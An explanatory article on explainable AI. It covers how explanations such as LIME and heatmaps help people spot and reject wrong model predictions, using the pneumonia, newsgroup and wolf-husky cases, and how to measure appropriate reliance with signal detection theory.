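# How explanations help people distrust wrong AI predictions

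## Two uses of an explanation: accepting a prediction and rejecting it

An explanation of an AI prediction is text, highlighting or a set of examples that a system displays with the prediction to show why the model made it. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) designs these explanations and studies how people use them. The field grew as neural networks replaced models that people could read line by line, and as concern rose about opaque models in medicine, lending and the courts. A doctor or loan officer who has to act on a prediction can treat a sensible explanation as support for accepting it, and one that makes no sense as grounds for rejecting it.

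A pneumonia project from the mid-1990s gives an example of rejecting a prediction. The researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of dying so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, a list of readable if-then rules, included a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

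Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, since the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. A person had to read the rule and question it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, points out that this takes no medical training. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see the pattern in them. The researchers knew ways to repair that fault, but they still did not use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

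### Explanations, trust and reliance

The asthma rule was part of the model itself, so people could read it directly. Neural networks have no such readable rules, so researchers use post hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after the prediction. Many of these are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input, such as a word or a region of an image, contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the first popular methods, LIME, and illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about the disease.

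A post hoc explanation is generated in a separate step from the prediction, so it can misrepresent the model. An explanation is faithful if it shows what led to the prediction, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a person. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and an unfaithful explanation may hide a fault or suggest one that does not exist.

The faults that feature attributions have become known for exposing are spurious signals, meaning input features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training, a figure that would tempt most people to trust it. The explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred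 in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. (Asthma is a slightly different case. It does bear on pneumonia, but the hospitals' treatment had reversed its apparent effect.)

What the user does with such a discovery depends on both trust and reliance, which everyday speech does not clearly separate. Trust and distrust are attitudes towards a system, while reliance is acting on its predictions. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Some papers call over-reliance "overtrust" or "misuse", and under-reliance "disuse". *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) suggests that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In its experiment, 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then saw the guesses of a simulated AI that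 was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written to sound convincing and that had no basis in any model. Fewer people in this group followed the AI's suggestions, yet the group reported more trust in it. Only 31 of the 80 filled in the trust questionnaire, so the result is fragile, but it is a fair reason to observe what people do as well as ask them how they feel.

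In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish well-founded distrust from unfounded distrust. They tie trust to a "contract", a particular behaviour that the user counts on, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes the model can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. She distrusts the model if she believes it cannot keep the contract and therefore does not accept that vulnerability. Distrust is more than a lack of trust because it includes this belief about the model, and someone with nothing at stake neither trusts nor distrusts it.

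Whether trust or distrust is warranted depends on what caused it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, which means the trust would change if someone made the model better or worse at keeping the contract. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. That trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good, because it would stay the same if the model's predictions got worse. Distrust is warranted if the model's inability to keep the contract caused it. A driver who ignores a reliable navigation system out of a general suspicion of new technology has unwarranted distrust. So does a doctor who rejects a model's faulty diagnosis because she dislikes computers, even though she is right to reject it in this case. An explanation that exposes a fault can make the fault itself the cause of the user's distrust.

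### Which use the research has favoured

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish two "utilities" of an explanation, indicating that a prediction is correct and indicating that it is false. They argue that research has concentrated on the first and neglected the second. Their main evidence is the LIME paper, whose worked examples show explanations exposing bad classifiers. But when Ribeiro and colleagues state the general benefit of explanations in that paper, they say that explanations get people to trust and use machine learning, provided that the explanations are faithful and intelligible. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), Peters and Visser find the same pattern across much of the literature: authors say in general terms that explanations will create trust, but mention critical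 reflection or distrust when they describe what their own methods do.

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the broad promise the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." To show that the claim is widespread, they give a dozen quotations that assert it more or less bluntly and five more cautious ones, most of which speak of "appropriate" trust. They picked the quotations as illustrations, so the ratio isn't evidence about the field as a whole. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics principles, reports that many of the papers it covers make the same assumption, with unclear evidence for it and little discussion of whether the explanations were accurate.

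The habit of judging explanations by whether they increase acceptance began before deep (many-layered) neural networks became successful in about 2012. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, trace it to the recommender systems of around 2000. The builders of those systems understood their own software well enough and wanted a sceptical public to accept it, so researchers tested which explanations raised acceptance. Researchers kept using this standard even when builders no longer understood their own models. Davis and colleagues date the shift towards "appropriate trust" to 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA announced its explainable AI programme.

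By 2021, the evidence that explanations raise trust was already mixed. Kästner and colleagues cite studies in which explanations raised trust, made no difference, or lowered it. They offer three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust: the person may already trust the system completely, may be unable to understand or use the explanation, or may learn from it that the system has a problem. In the third case, if the system really has a problem, the explanation has worked by lowering trust, but an experiment that measures only average trust will count the result as a failure.

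Research on explanations has focused more on helping people accept predictions than on helping them reject predictions, though some researchers have recognized both uses. Jacovi and colleagues list increasing users' distrust in untrustworthy AI among the aims of explainable AI, alongside increasing trust in trustworthy AI. Their analysis then concentrates on trust because they consider the step from there to distrust straightforward. Visser and colleagues disagree and propose treating distrust as a dimension separate from trust.

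### When the reason and the output come apart

A user who finds a bad reason behind a prediction still has to decide whether to distrust only that prediction or the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the same distinction for trust, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor who sees that a low risk score rests on the patient's asthma can discard that score and still use the model for other patients. The pneumonia researchers had to decide about whole models, and they rejected the neural networks outright. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but because it was readable, they could change its weight on asthma and keep the rest.

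Bad reasons and wrong outputs do not always occur together, so the two decisions can differ. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, set out the combinations in a "reasonability matrix". They trained an image classifier to label photographs as showing a man or a woman, and used heatmaps, a form of feature attribution, to mark the regions that contributed most to each label. Three people judged the heatmaps for 750 test photographs by majority vote. A heatmap counted as reasonable only if the marked region contained enough detail to classify the person and nothing irrelevant. The grid below gives their example of each combination, with the number of photographs in each cell for the baseline model.

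| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The heatmap marks features of the person, and the label is correct (306) | The heatmap marks a bicycle rather than the man, and the label is correct (310) |
| **Wrong output** | The heatmap marks a man's beard, and the label is wrong (33) | The heatmap marks a horse, and the label is wrong (101) |

An explanation helps the user decide correctly when the reason and the output are both sound or both bad. The difficulty is in the other two cells. The label on the bicycle photograph is correct, so a test of accuracy counts it as a success, but the model's fault will surface when a woman appears with a bicycle. The explanation is therefore a reason to distrust the model but not to reject this label. The "Posting" classifier belongs in the same cell whenever it labels an atheist's message correctly. About half of the image classifier's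 616 correct labels also fall in this cell because their heatmaps were unsound. The strict standard probably inflates that figure, since a heatmap that covered both the man and the bicycle would also have failed.

The beard photograph is worse for the user because the heatmap marks the beard, a sensible region to look at, and the label is still wrong. A heatmap shows which region influenced the prediction but not how the model used it, so the user gets no warning and may well be reassured. Gao and colleagues suggest that such errors come from a shortage of similar photographs in the training data, which no heatmap would reveal. About a quarter of the wrong labels (33 of 134) came with a sensible heatmap like this one.

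*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) reports both mismatches in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. The models could extract information from the relevant part of a picture without attending to it strongly. When a right answer seems to rest on the wrong regions, the model may therefore still have used the right evidence, and the map may be incomplete.

### Why lowering trust is a different task

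Visser and colleagues explain that a person who is less willing to rely on a system will rely less on all its predictions, including the right ones. Designers who want people to reject wrong predictions therefore can't simply reverse earlier designers' efforts to increase trust. To avoid over-reliance, people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a prediction, and this ability should stop them from relying on it if, and only if, doing so would be wrong.

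Suppose that a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that a user accepts 90% of its predictions without being able to tell which are right. She accepts 18 wrong predictions and rejects 8 right ones. If a warning then makes her more suspicious and she accepts only 60%, she accepts 12 wrong predictions, 6 fewer than before, and rejects 32 right ones, 24 more than before. She therefore rejects four more right predictions for each wrong one she avoids accepting. In general this ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so it rises as the model improves and reaches 19 at 95% accuracy. The tradeoff may be worthwhile where accepting a wrong prediction could kill someone, but then it may be more sensible to use the model less, which people can do without explanations of its predictions.

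The warning changed the user's acceptance bias, her tendency to accept predictions whether they are right or wrong. It did not improve her discrimination, her ability to accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. To help people distrust wrong predictions, an explanation has to improve discrimination.

Nobody in Gao and colleagues' study actually accepted or rejected labels, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how much the heatmaps could have helped. A user who accepted every label would have accepted 134 errors. A user who rejected every label with an unsound heatmap would have avoided 101 of those errors but also rejected 310 correct labels, about three for each error avoided. Rejecting labels at random would have meant losing about 4.6 correct labels for each error avoided. The heatmaps would have helped her tell wrong labels from correct ones, but using them this way on single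 photographs would still have produced far more mistakes than accepting everything. It would have been the better choice only if she considered a wrong acceptance more than three times as bad as a wrong rejection.

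## How an explanation exposes a bad reason: LIME step by step

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction at a time. It changes the input in many small ways, records how the model's prediction changes, and summarises the pattern as a short list of weights. LIME is model-agnostic because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simpler classifier. The weights are local, meaning they describe how the model behaves only for inputs close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limit because a short description of a complex model is rarely accurate everywhere but can be accurate enough to use around a single input.

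### From a prediction to a list of weights

LIME first divides the input into components that a person can recognise. For text, these are words, even if the classifier itself represents words as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. For images, they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A string of ones and zeros, written x′, records which components are present.

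The program then makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each missing a random selection of components. An April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, gives the example "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". For images, the program greys out the missing patches. The model makes a prediction for every copy. If the predictions change sharply when "hate" is missing but hardly at all when "this" is missing, the model's prediction for the original sentence depends far more on "hate" than on "this".

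A copy that has lost one word is better evidence about the original sentence than a copy that has lost most of them. LIME therefore weights each copy z by its distance from the original x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which treats each list of words as a vector and depends on the angle between the two vectors. For a three-word post, a copy missing one word is at a distance of about 0.18 from the original, and a copy missing two is at about 0.42. With σ = 0.5, their weights are 0.87 and 0.49, while the original has a weight of 1.

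Finally, LIME fits a simple model g to the predictions f(z) that the original model made for the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear model, which adds up one weight for each component present. (Their formula omits the intercept, a constant that later descriptions of LIME include.) A good fit is one that makes this loss small:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy, the loss squares the difference between the two models' predictions and multiplies the result by the copy's proximity weight. An error on a close copy therefore adds more to the loss than the same error on a distant one.

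A linear model with hundreds of words might fit well, but nobody could read it. The full objective therefore adds a penalty Ω(g) for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

Here G is the set of candidate simple models, and ξ(x) is the one chosen as the explanation. For text and images, the penalty is zero for up to K components and infinite for more, so an explanation can have at most K. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so the program selects K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then computes the final weights by least squares.

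The result only approximates the original model, so it may not be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole photograph, so no list of patches can explain the label. A linear model will also fit badly if the original model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. One way to check the fit is to calculate R² on the altered copies, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does. A value of 1 means the simple model reproduces the predictions perfectly, and a negative value means it does worse than a constant guess.

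Reducing σ to focus more closely on the input does not always help. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that the linear model may degenerate as σ approaches zero. In the three-word post, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the weight of a copy that lacks one word from 0.87 to 0.03, leaving almost nothing to compare the original with.

Because LIME chooses the copies at random, two runs on the same input can also produce different lists. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method, points out that a user who sees this cannot tell where the instability comes from. Some predictions may be affected more than others. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, the explanations of detected faults were consistent across runs, but those of a neural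 network's energy predictions varied more near the boundaries between building types. A user who sees only one run could miss a spurious signal that another run would have listed.

### Discounting a bad reason

Suppose a classifier labels a newsgroup post "Atheism" and LIME produces the weights below, which are invented for this example. The score approximates the classifier's probability for "Atheism", and any score above 0.5 gives that label.

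| | Explanation as displayed | Header words discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "Posting" | +0.25 | 0 |
| "Host" | +0.15 | 0 |
| "church" | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Score** | **0.65** | **0.25** |
| **Label** | Atheism | Christianity |

"Posting" and "Host" come from the message's header, and a reader knows that they have nothing to do with religious belief. If she sets their weights to zero and keeps the rest, the score falls to 0.25 and the label flips. The prediction therefore depended on the header, and she should distrust it. The only word on the list related to religion, "church", counts against the label. The label could still be correct, since the author may well be an atheist, but the classifier's prediction isn't a good reason to believe it.

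A prediction is not always untrustworthy when header words contribute to it. If the same post had also contained "atheist" with a weight of +0.30, the score would have been 0.95 with the header words and 0.55 without them. The label would have been the same either way, so rejecting it merely because "Posting" was on the list would have been a mistake.

The score of 0.25 comes from the linear model, not the classifier, but the user can check it by deleting the words and running the classifier again. The blog post *LIME* does this for a classifier that gave a post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The header words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing them should have reduced the probability to 0.31, and the classifier's new prediction was close to that. *Black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for the software library ELI5, recommends the same check to make sure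 that an explanation is not "just a nice-looking lie". In its example, after words such as "kidney", "stones" and "medication" were deleted from a medical post, the classifier gave a Christianity newsgroup a higher probability (0.41) than the medical one (0.38).

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of discounting with simulated users before testing it with people. They trained four types of classifier to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, then marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed the marked features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation, which listed up to ten features. It distrusted a prediction if discounting the marked features on that list changed the linear model's label, as in the example above.

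The researchers scored the simulated users by F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the users trusted. Across the eight combinations of classifier and dataset, users given LIME's explanations scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. Users given explanations from Parzen, an older method that approximates the whole classifier, scored between 81.7 and 94.3. Those given explanations from a greedy method, which removes the most influential features one by one until the prediction changes, scored between 45.0 and 58.1, and those given random lists of features scored between 14.2 and 14.8.

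The rules are a large part of why the greedy and random methods scored low. Their explanations have no weights to discount, so their simulated users distrusted a prediction if any marked feature was on the list. A random list of ten features has about a 6% chance of containing no marked feature (0.75 to the tenth power), so the user with random lists distrusted nearly every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because LIME's and Parzen's users both applied the discounting rule. LIME led Parzen by 1.9 to 12.6 points.

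Even the high scores are hard to interpret as success at rejecting bad predictions, because F1 here is calculated for the trustworthy ones. If 90% of the predictions had been trustworthy, a user who trusted all of them would have scored about 95. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report what percentage were trustworthy.

The test also counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it depended on a marked feature and trustworthy if it did not, regardless of whether the label was correct. The results are therefore mainly evidence that LIME's lists are faithful enough to reveal when a prediction depends on a bad feature. A separate test supports this. For classifiers that used at most ten features per review, LIME's lists contained more than 90% of the features the classifiers had used. The results do not show whether a person would recognise a feature as bad, because the simulated user was given the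 bad features from the start.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

A person judging a whole model needs to see more than one explanation but has time for only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the cases with a procedure called submodular pick. It first explains every available case and gives each feature an importance score, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the cases. It selects cases one at a time, each time adding the case whose explanation contributes the most total importance from features not yet covered. Once the user has seen a post explained by "Posting", another post with the same explanation adds nothing. This selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It favours features that matter in many cases, so the user may never see a fault that affects only a few predictions.

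The researchers then asked whether people without training in machine learning could use these explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. One was the "Posting" classifier. The other had learned the same task from a version of the data from which the researchers had removed many of the features that would not generalise. To find out which was better, they collected 819 Christian and 819 atheist web pages from outside the newsgroups.

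| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone judging by the held-out posts would have chosen the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with a basic knowledge of religion. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Four groups of 100 people each saw a different combination of explanation method (LIME or greedy) and post selection (random or submodular pick). Ribeiro and colleagues report that all four groups were good at picking the better classifier. People did much better with submodular pick than with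 random posts, and better with LIME than with the greedy method.

The study had no group that read the posts without explanations, so we can't tell exactly how much the explanations contributed. Some indirect evidence suggests that reading alone would not have been enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the serious problems. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same flaw. The task was also easier than judging one model alone, because a participant who saw "Posting" on one side and religious words on the other only had to prefer the religious words. She never had to decide whether the classifier she preferred was good enough to use, and with 69% accuracy it might not have been.

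In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers used the explanations to repair the original classifier. Ten people marked words that they thought it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the ten results, and five more on each of those, which produced 250 classifiers by the end of the third round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the users selected 174 of them. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 11 minutes for all three. One cleaning would not have been enough, because after the researchers removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

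### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the same paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "Wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

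Twenty-seven graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow labelled "Husky" and a husky on snow labelled "Wolf". The researchers asked the participants whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the explanations, which highlighted the patches that counted towards the label, and asked the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

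| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is the stronger result. Someone who had merely become more suspicious would have had no particular reason to mention snow, so the answers suggest that the explanations made people aware of the actual fault. This matters because all 27 participants judged the same bad classifier, so any fall in trust counted as an improvement, even if it came from a general suspicion of AI. Giving half of the participants a sound classifier could have distinguished general suspicion from awareness of the fault, since only general suspicion would have lowered trust in both classifiers.

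The experiment also had no control group. The same people answered twice, and by the second time they had already thought about the question and could guess that the researchers expected a change. Seventeen of them distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanation, and 12 had already worked out the likely cue from the ten photographs, two of which revealed it. Some of the same change might have appeared in a group that looked at the photographs again without explanations.

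The sample is also small, and the published totals do not show who changed their minds. If seven people stopped trusting the classifier and nobody started, an exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.016. If all ten who trusted it stopped and three others started, the p-value is about 0.09, which would not usually count as significant. The increase in people naming snow is significant however individual answers changed, with a p-value below 0.003.

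The fault was very easy to recognise. Snow is visible, covers a separate part of the photograph, and has an everyday name, so participants who saw the highlighted patches only had to say what was in them. The participants also knew about spurious correlations, which is why the researchers had chosen them. The experiment does not show whether people would detect a spurious signal that nobody had named in advance, or one with no clear place in the image. *bLIMEy* (2019), a paper on building explanation methods like LIME, argues that user studies lack an agreed objective and "often entail confirmation bias". Such bias is a real risk when researchers plant the fault themselves and select photographs that display it.

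The experiment shows that an explanation can lead informed people to a simple, visible fault that many of them had missed. Participants did not accept or reject individual labels. It was right to distrust this classifier, but eight of its ten labels were correct, and rejecting all ten would have meant rejecting those too.

### A sensible explanation of a wrong label

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to Inception, a Google image classifier that they had not tampered with. For a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, the classifier's first choice was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, followed by "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. The researchers say this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier, even though its first choice is wrong,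 because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably.

This is a defensible judgement about the model. A classifier that confuses two kinds of guitar because of their fretboards is probably more useful than one that recognises guitars by the carpet underneath them. But "Why Should I Trust You?" did not test the effect on users, and more trust is the wrong result for a user who has to decide whether to accept "electric guitar". Like the heatmap of the man's beard, the explanation shows a sensible reason for a wrong label. The classifier's probability of 0.32 was a better warning in this case, because it implied that the label was more likely to be wrong than right.

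Part of the problem is what LIME displays. It explains each class separately, so the highlighted fretboard is a better explanation of why the model predicted a guitar than of why it predicted electric rather than acoustic. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues also show only the patches that count towards a class. The invented newsgroup explanation gave the reader a reason to doubt the label by including "church" with a negative weight. An image explanation in this style leaves out such evidence.

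LIME can also produce a reasonable-sounding explanation for a wrong class. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction to the method, describes a photograph of a tree frog to which Inception gave some probability of being a pool table. LIME highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which, according to the article, resemble billiard balls on a green background. Anyone can see that "pool table" is wrong without an explanation. But a person who can't tell an electric guitar from an acoustic one wouldn't recognize a mix-up between them, and highlighting the fretboard wouldn't help, because both instruments have one.

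## Measuring whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier, and which of two classifiers they preferred. To find out whether an explanation helps people reject wrong predictions, researchers need to show people both right and wrong predictions and record which ones they accept. Some of the most common ways of summarising those decisions can make a harmful explanation look helpful.

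Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right. One group of users sees only the predictions. A second group also sees persuasive explanations, which make every prediction sound convincing, and a third instead sees the predictions with revealing explanations, which often expose the fault in a wrong prediction. Rejecting a prediction means giving the opposite answer, so a user who rejects a wrong prediction is always right. The table gives invented results.

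| | No explanation | Persuasive | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 91% | 72% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 78% | 81% | 84% |

### Why agreement, accuracy and trust are not enough

Agreement is the share of all predictions that users accept. By this measure the persuasive explanations did best and the revealing ones did worst, because accepting a wrong prediction counts the same as accepting a right one. Even when agreement is close to the model's accuracy, users may be accepting many wrong predictions. The group without explanations accepted 78% of the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time, but it accepted half of the wrong ones.

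The revealing explanations do rank first on accuracy. But the persuasive explanations also rank above no explanation, even though they halved the number of wrong predictions that users caught, from 10 to 5. Users made up for those 5 extra mistakes by accepting 8 more right predictions. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong prediction is more than 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (8 ÷ 5), the persuasive explanations did more harm than good. For a doctor deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home, accepting a wrong prediction is probably far more harmful than that.

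People's accuracy can also stay the same while their mistakes change. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendations came with explanations and signs of uncertainty.

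*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported agreement. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. A study needs to measure both, because making people more suspicious of all predictions would be enough to reduce over-reliance.

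Asking users how much they trust the model is no better, partly because stated trust only loosely predicts behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's answers to a trust questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly might only measure acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) found that people who reported more trust in an AI were more likely to switch to its advice both when it was right and when it was wrong.

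### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

Researchers can avoid these problems by calculating acceptance separately for right and wrong predictions:

H = right predictions accepted / all right predictions

F = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

Without explanations, H was 68/80 = 0.85 and F was 10/20 = 0.50. The revealing explanations left H unchanged and reduced F to 0.20, a clear improvement. The persuasive explanations raised H to 0.95 and F to 0.75. It is hard to tell from those two rates whether users' discrimination changed or they simply became more willing to accept predictions.

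Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to tell. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the usual version of the theory, each prediction gives the user an impression of how believable it is. The impressions of right and wrong predictions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with right predictions seeming more believable on average. The user accepts any prediction that seems more believable than some threshold. Two numbers then describe her behaviour:

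d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is 1.04. Sensitivity, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for a user who accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate. Acceptance bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative for a user who tends to accept predictions and positive for one who tends to reject them.

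| | No explanation | Persuasive | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.88 |
| c | −0.52 | −1.16 | −0.10 |
| False trust | 13% | 16% | 6% |

The persuasive explanations hardly changed d′, so users were about as good at telling right predictions from wrong ones as before. These explanations also made c much more negative, meaning that users accepted more of both right and wrong predictions. The revealing explanations increased d′ by about 80%.

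The change in bias also explains why the persuasive explanations raised accuracy. When most predictions are right, users with limited ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones are most accurate if they accept nearly all of them. For a d′ of 1.04 and a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy is highest at a c of about −1.34, and the persuasive explanations moved users close to that point. The highest accuracy is only about 82%, so a change in bias alone could not have matched the revealing explanations. If a wrong acceptance were four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best value of c would be zero, and the persuasive explanations would have moved users away from it.

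A strong acceptance bias is therefore not always a mistake. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice. A persuasive explanation might be useful in such a case, but it would not help people identify the AI's mistakes.

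False trust, in the last row of the table, is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) introduced this measure for explanations written by language models. Without explanations, false trust is 10 out of 78, or 13%. The measure is useful because users often want to know how likely a prediction they have accepted is to be wrong. But false trust can fall merely because users become more reluctant to accept any prediction, so researchers need to report H as well. It also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right only half the time, with the same H and F, false trust without explanations would be 37%.

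d′ is hard to calculate when each user sees only a few wrong predictions, because a user who rejects all of them has an F of zero and an infinite z(F). A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. A user who rejects all of 4 wrong predictions then has an F of 0.10, while one who rejects all of 20 has an F of 0.02. The second user gets a higher d′ for the same H, even though both rejected every wrong prediction, so researchers should compare users who saw equal numbers of wrong predictions.

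The assumption about bell curves may also be false. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) studies explanations of recommendations and uses an alternative, A′, that does not need this assumption. A′ is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In the example, it is 0.78 without explanations, 0.75 with persuasive ones and 0.89 with revealing ones, so the conclusion is the same.

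### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

H and F do not show how much the AI influenced a user. When she accepts a right prediction, it may have changed her mind, or she may already have reached the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer once before they see the AI's prediction and again afterwards. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the prediction differed, and calculate two ratios:

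Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right prediction / cases where the first answer was wrong and the prediction was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the prediction was wrong

Suppose the users in the example answer before seeing the AI's predictions, and their answers match 60 of the 80 right predictions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. That leaves 20 cases where they can switch to a right prediction and 12 where they can resist a wrong one. Suppose also that users keep any answer the AI agrees with, except that the revealing explanations lead them to abandon 5 of the 8 mistakes they shared with the AI.

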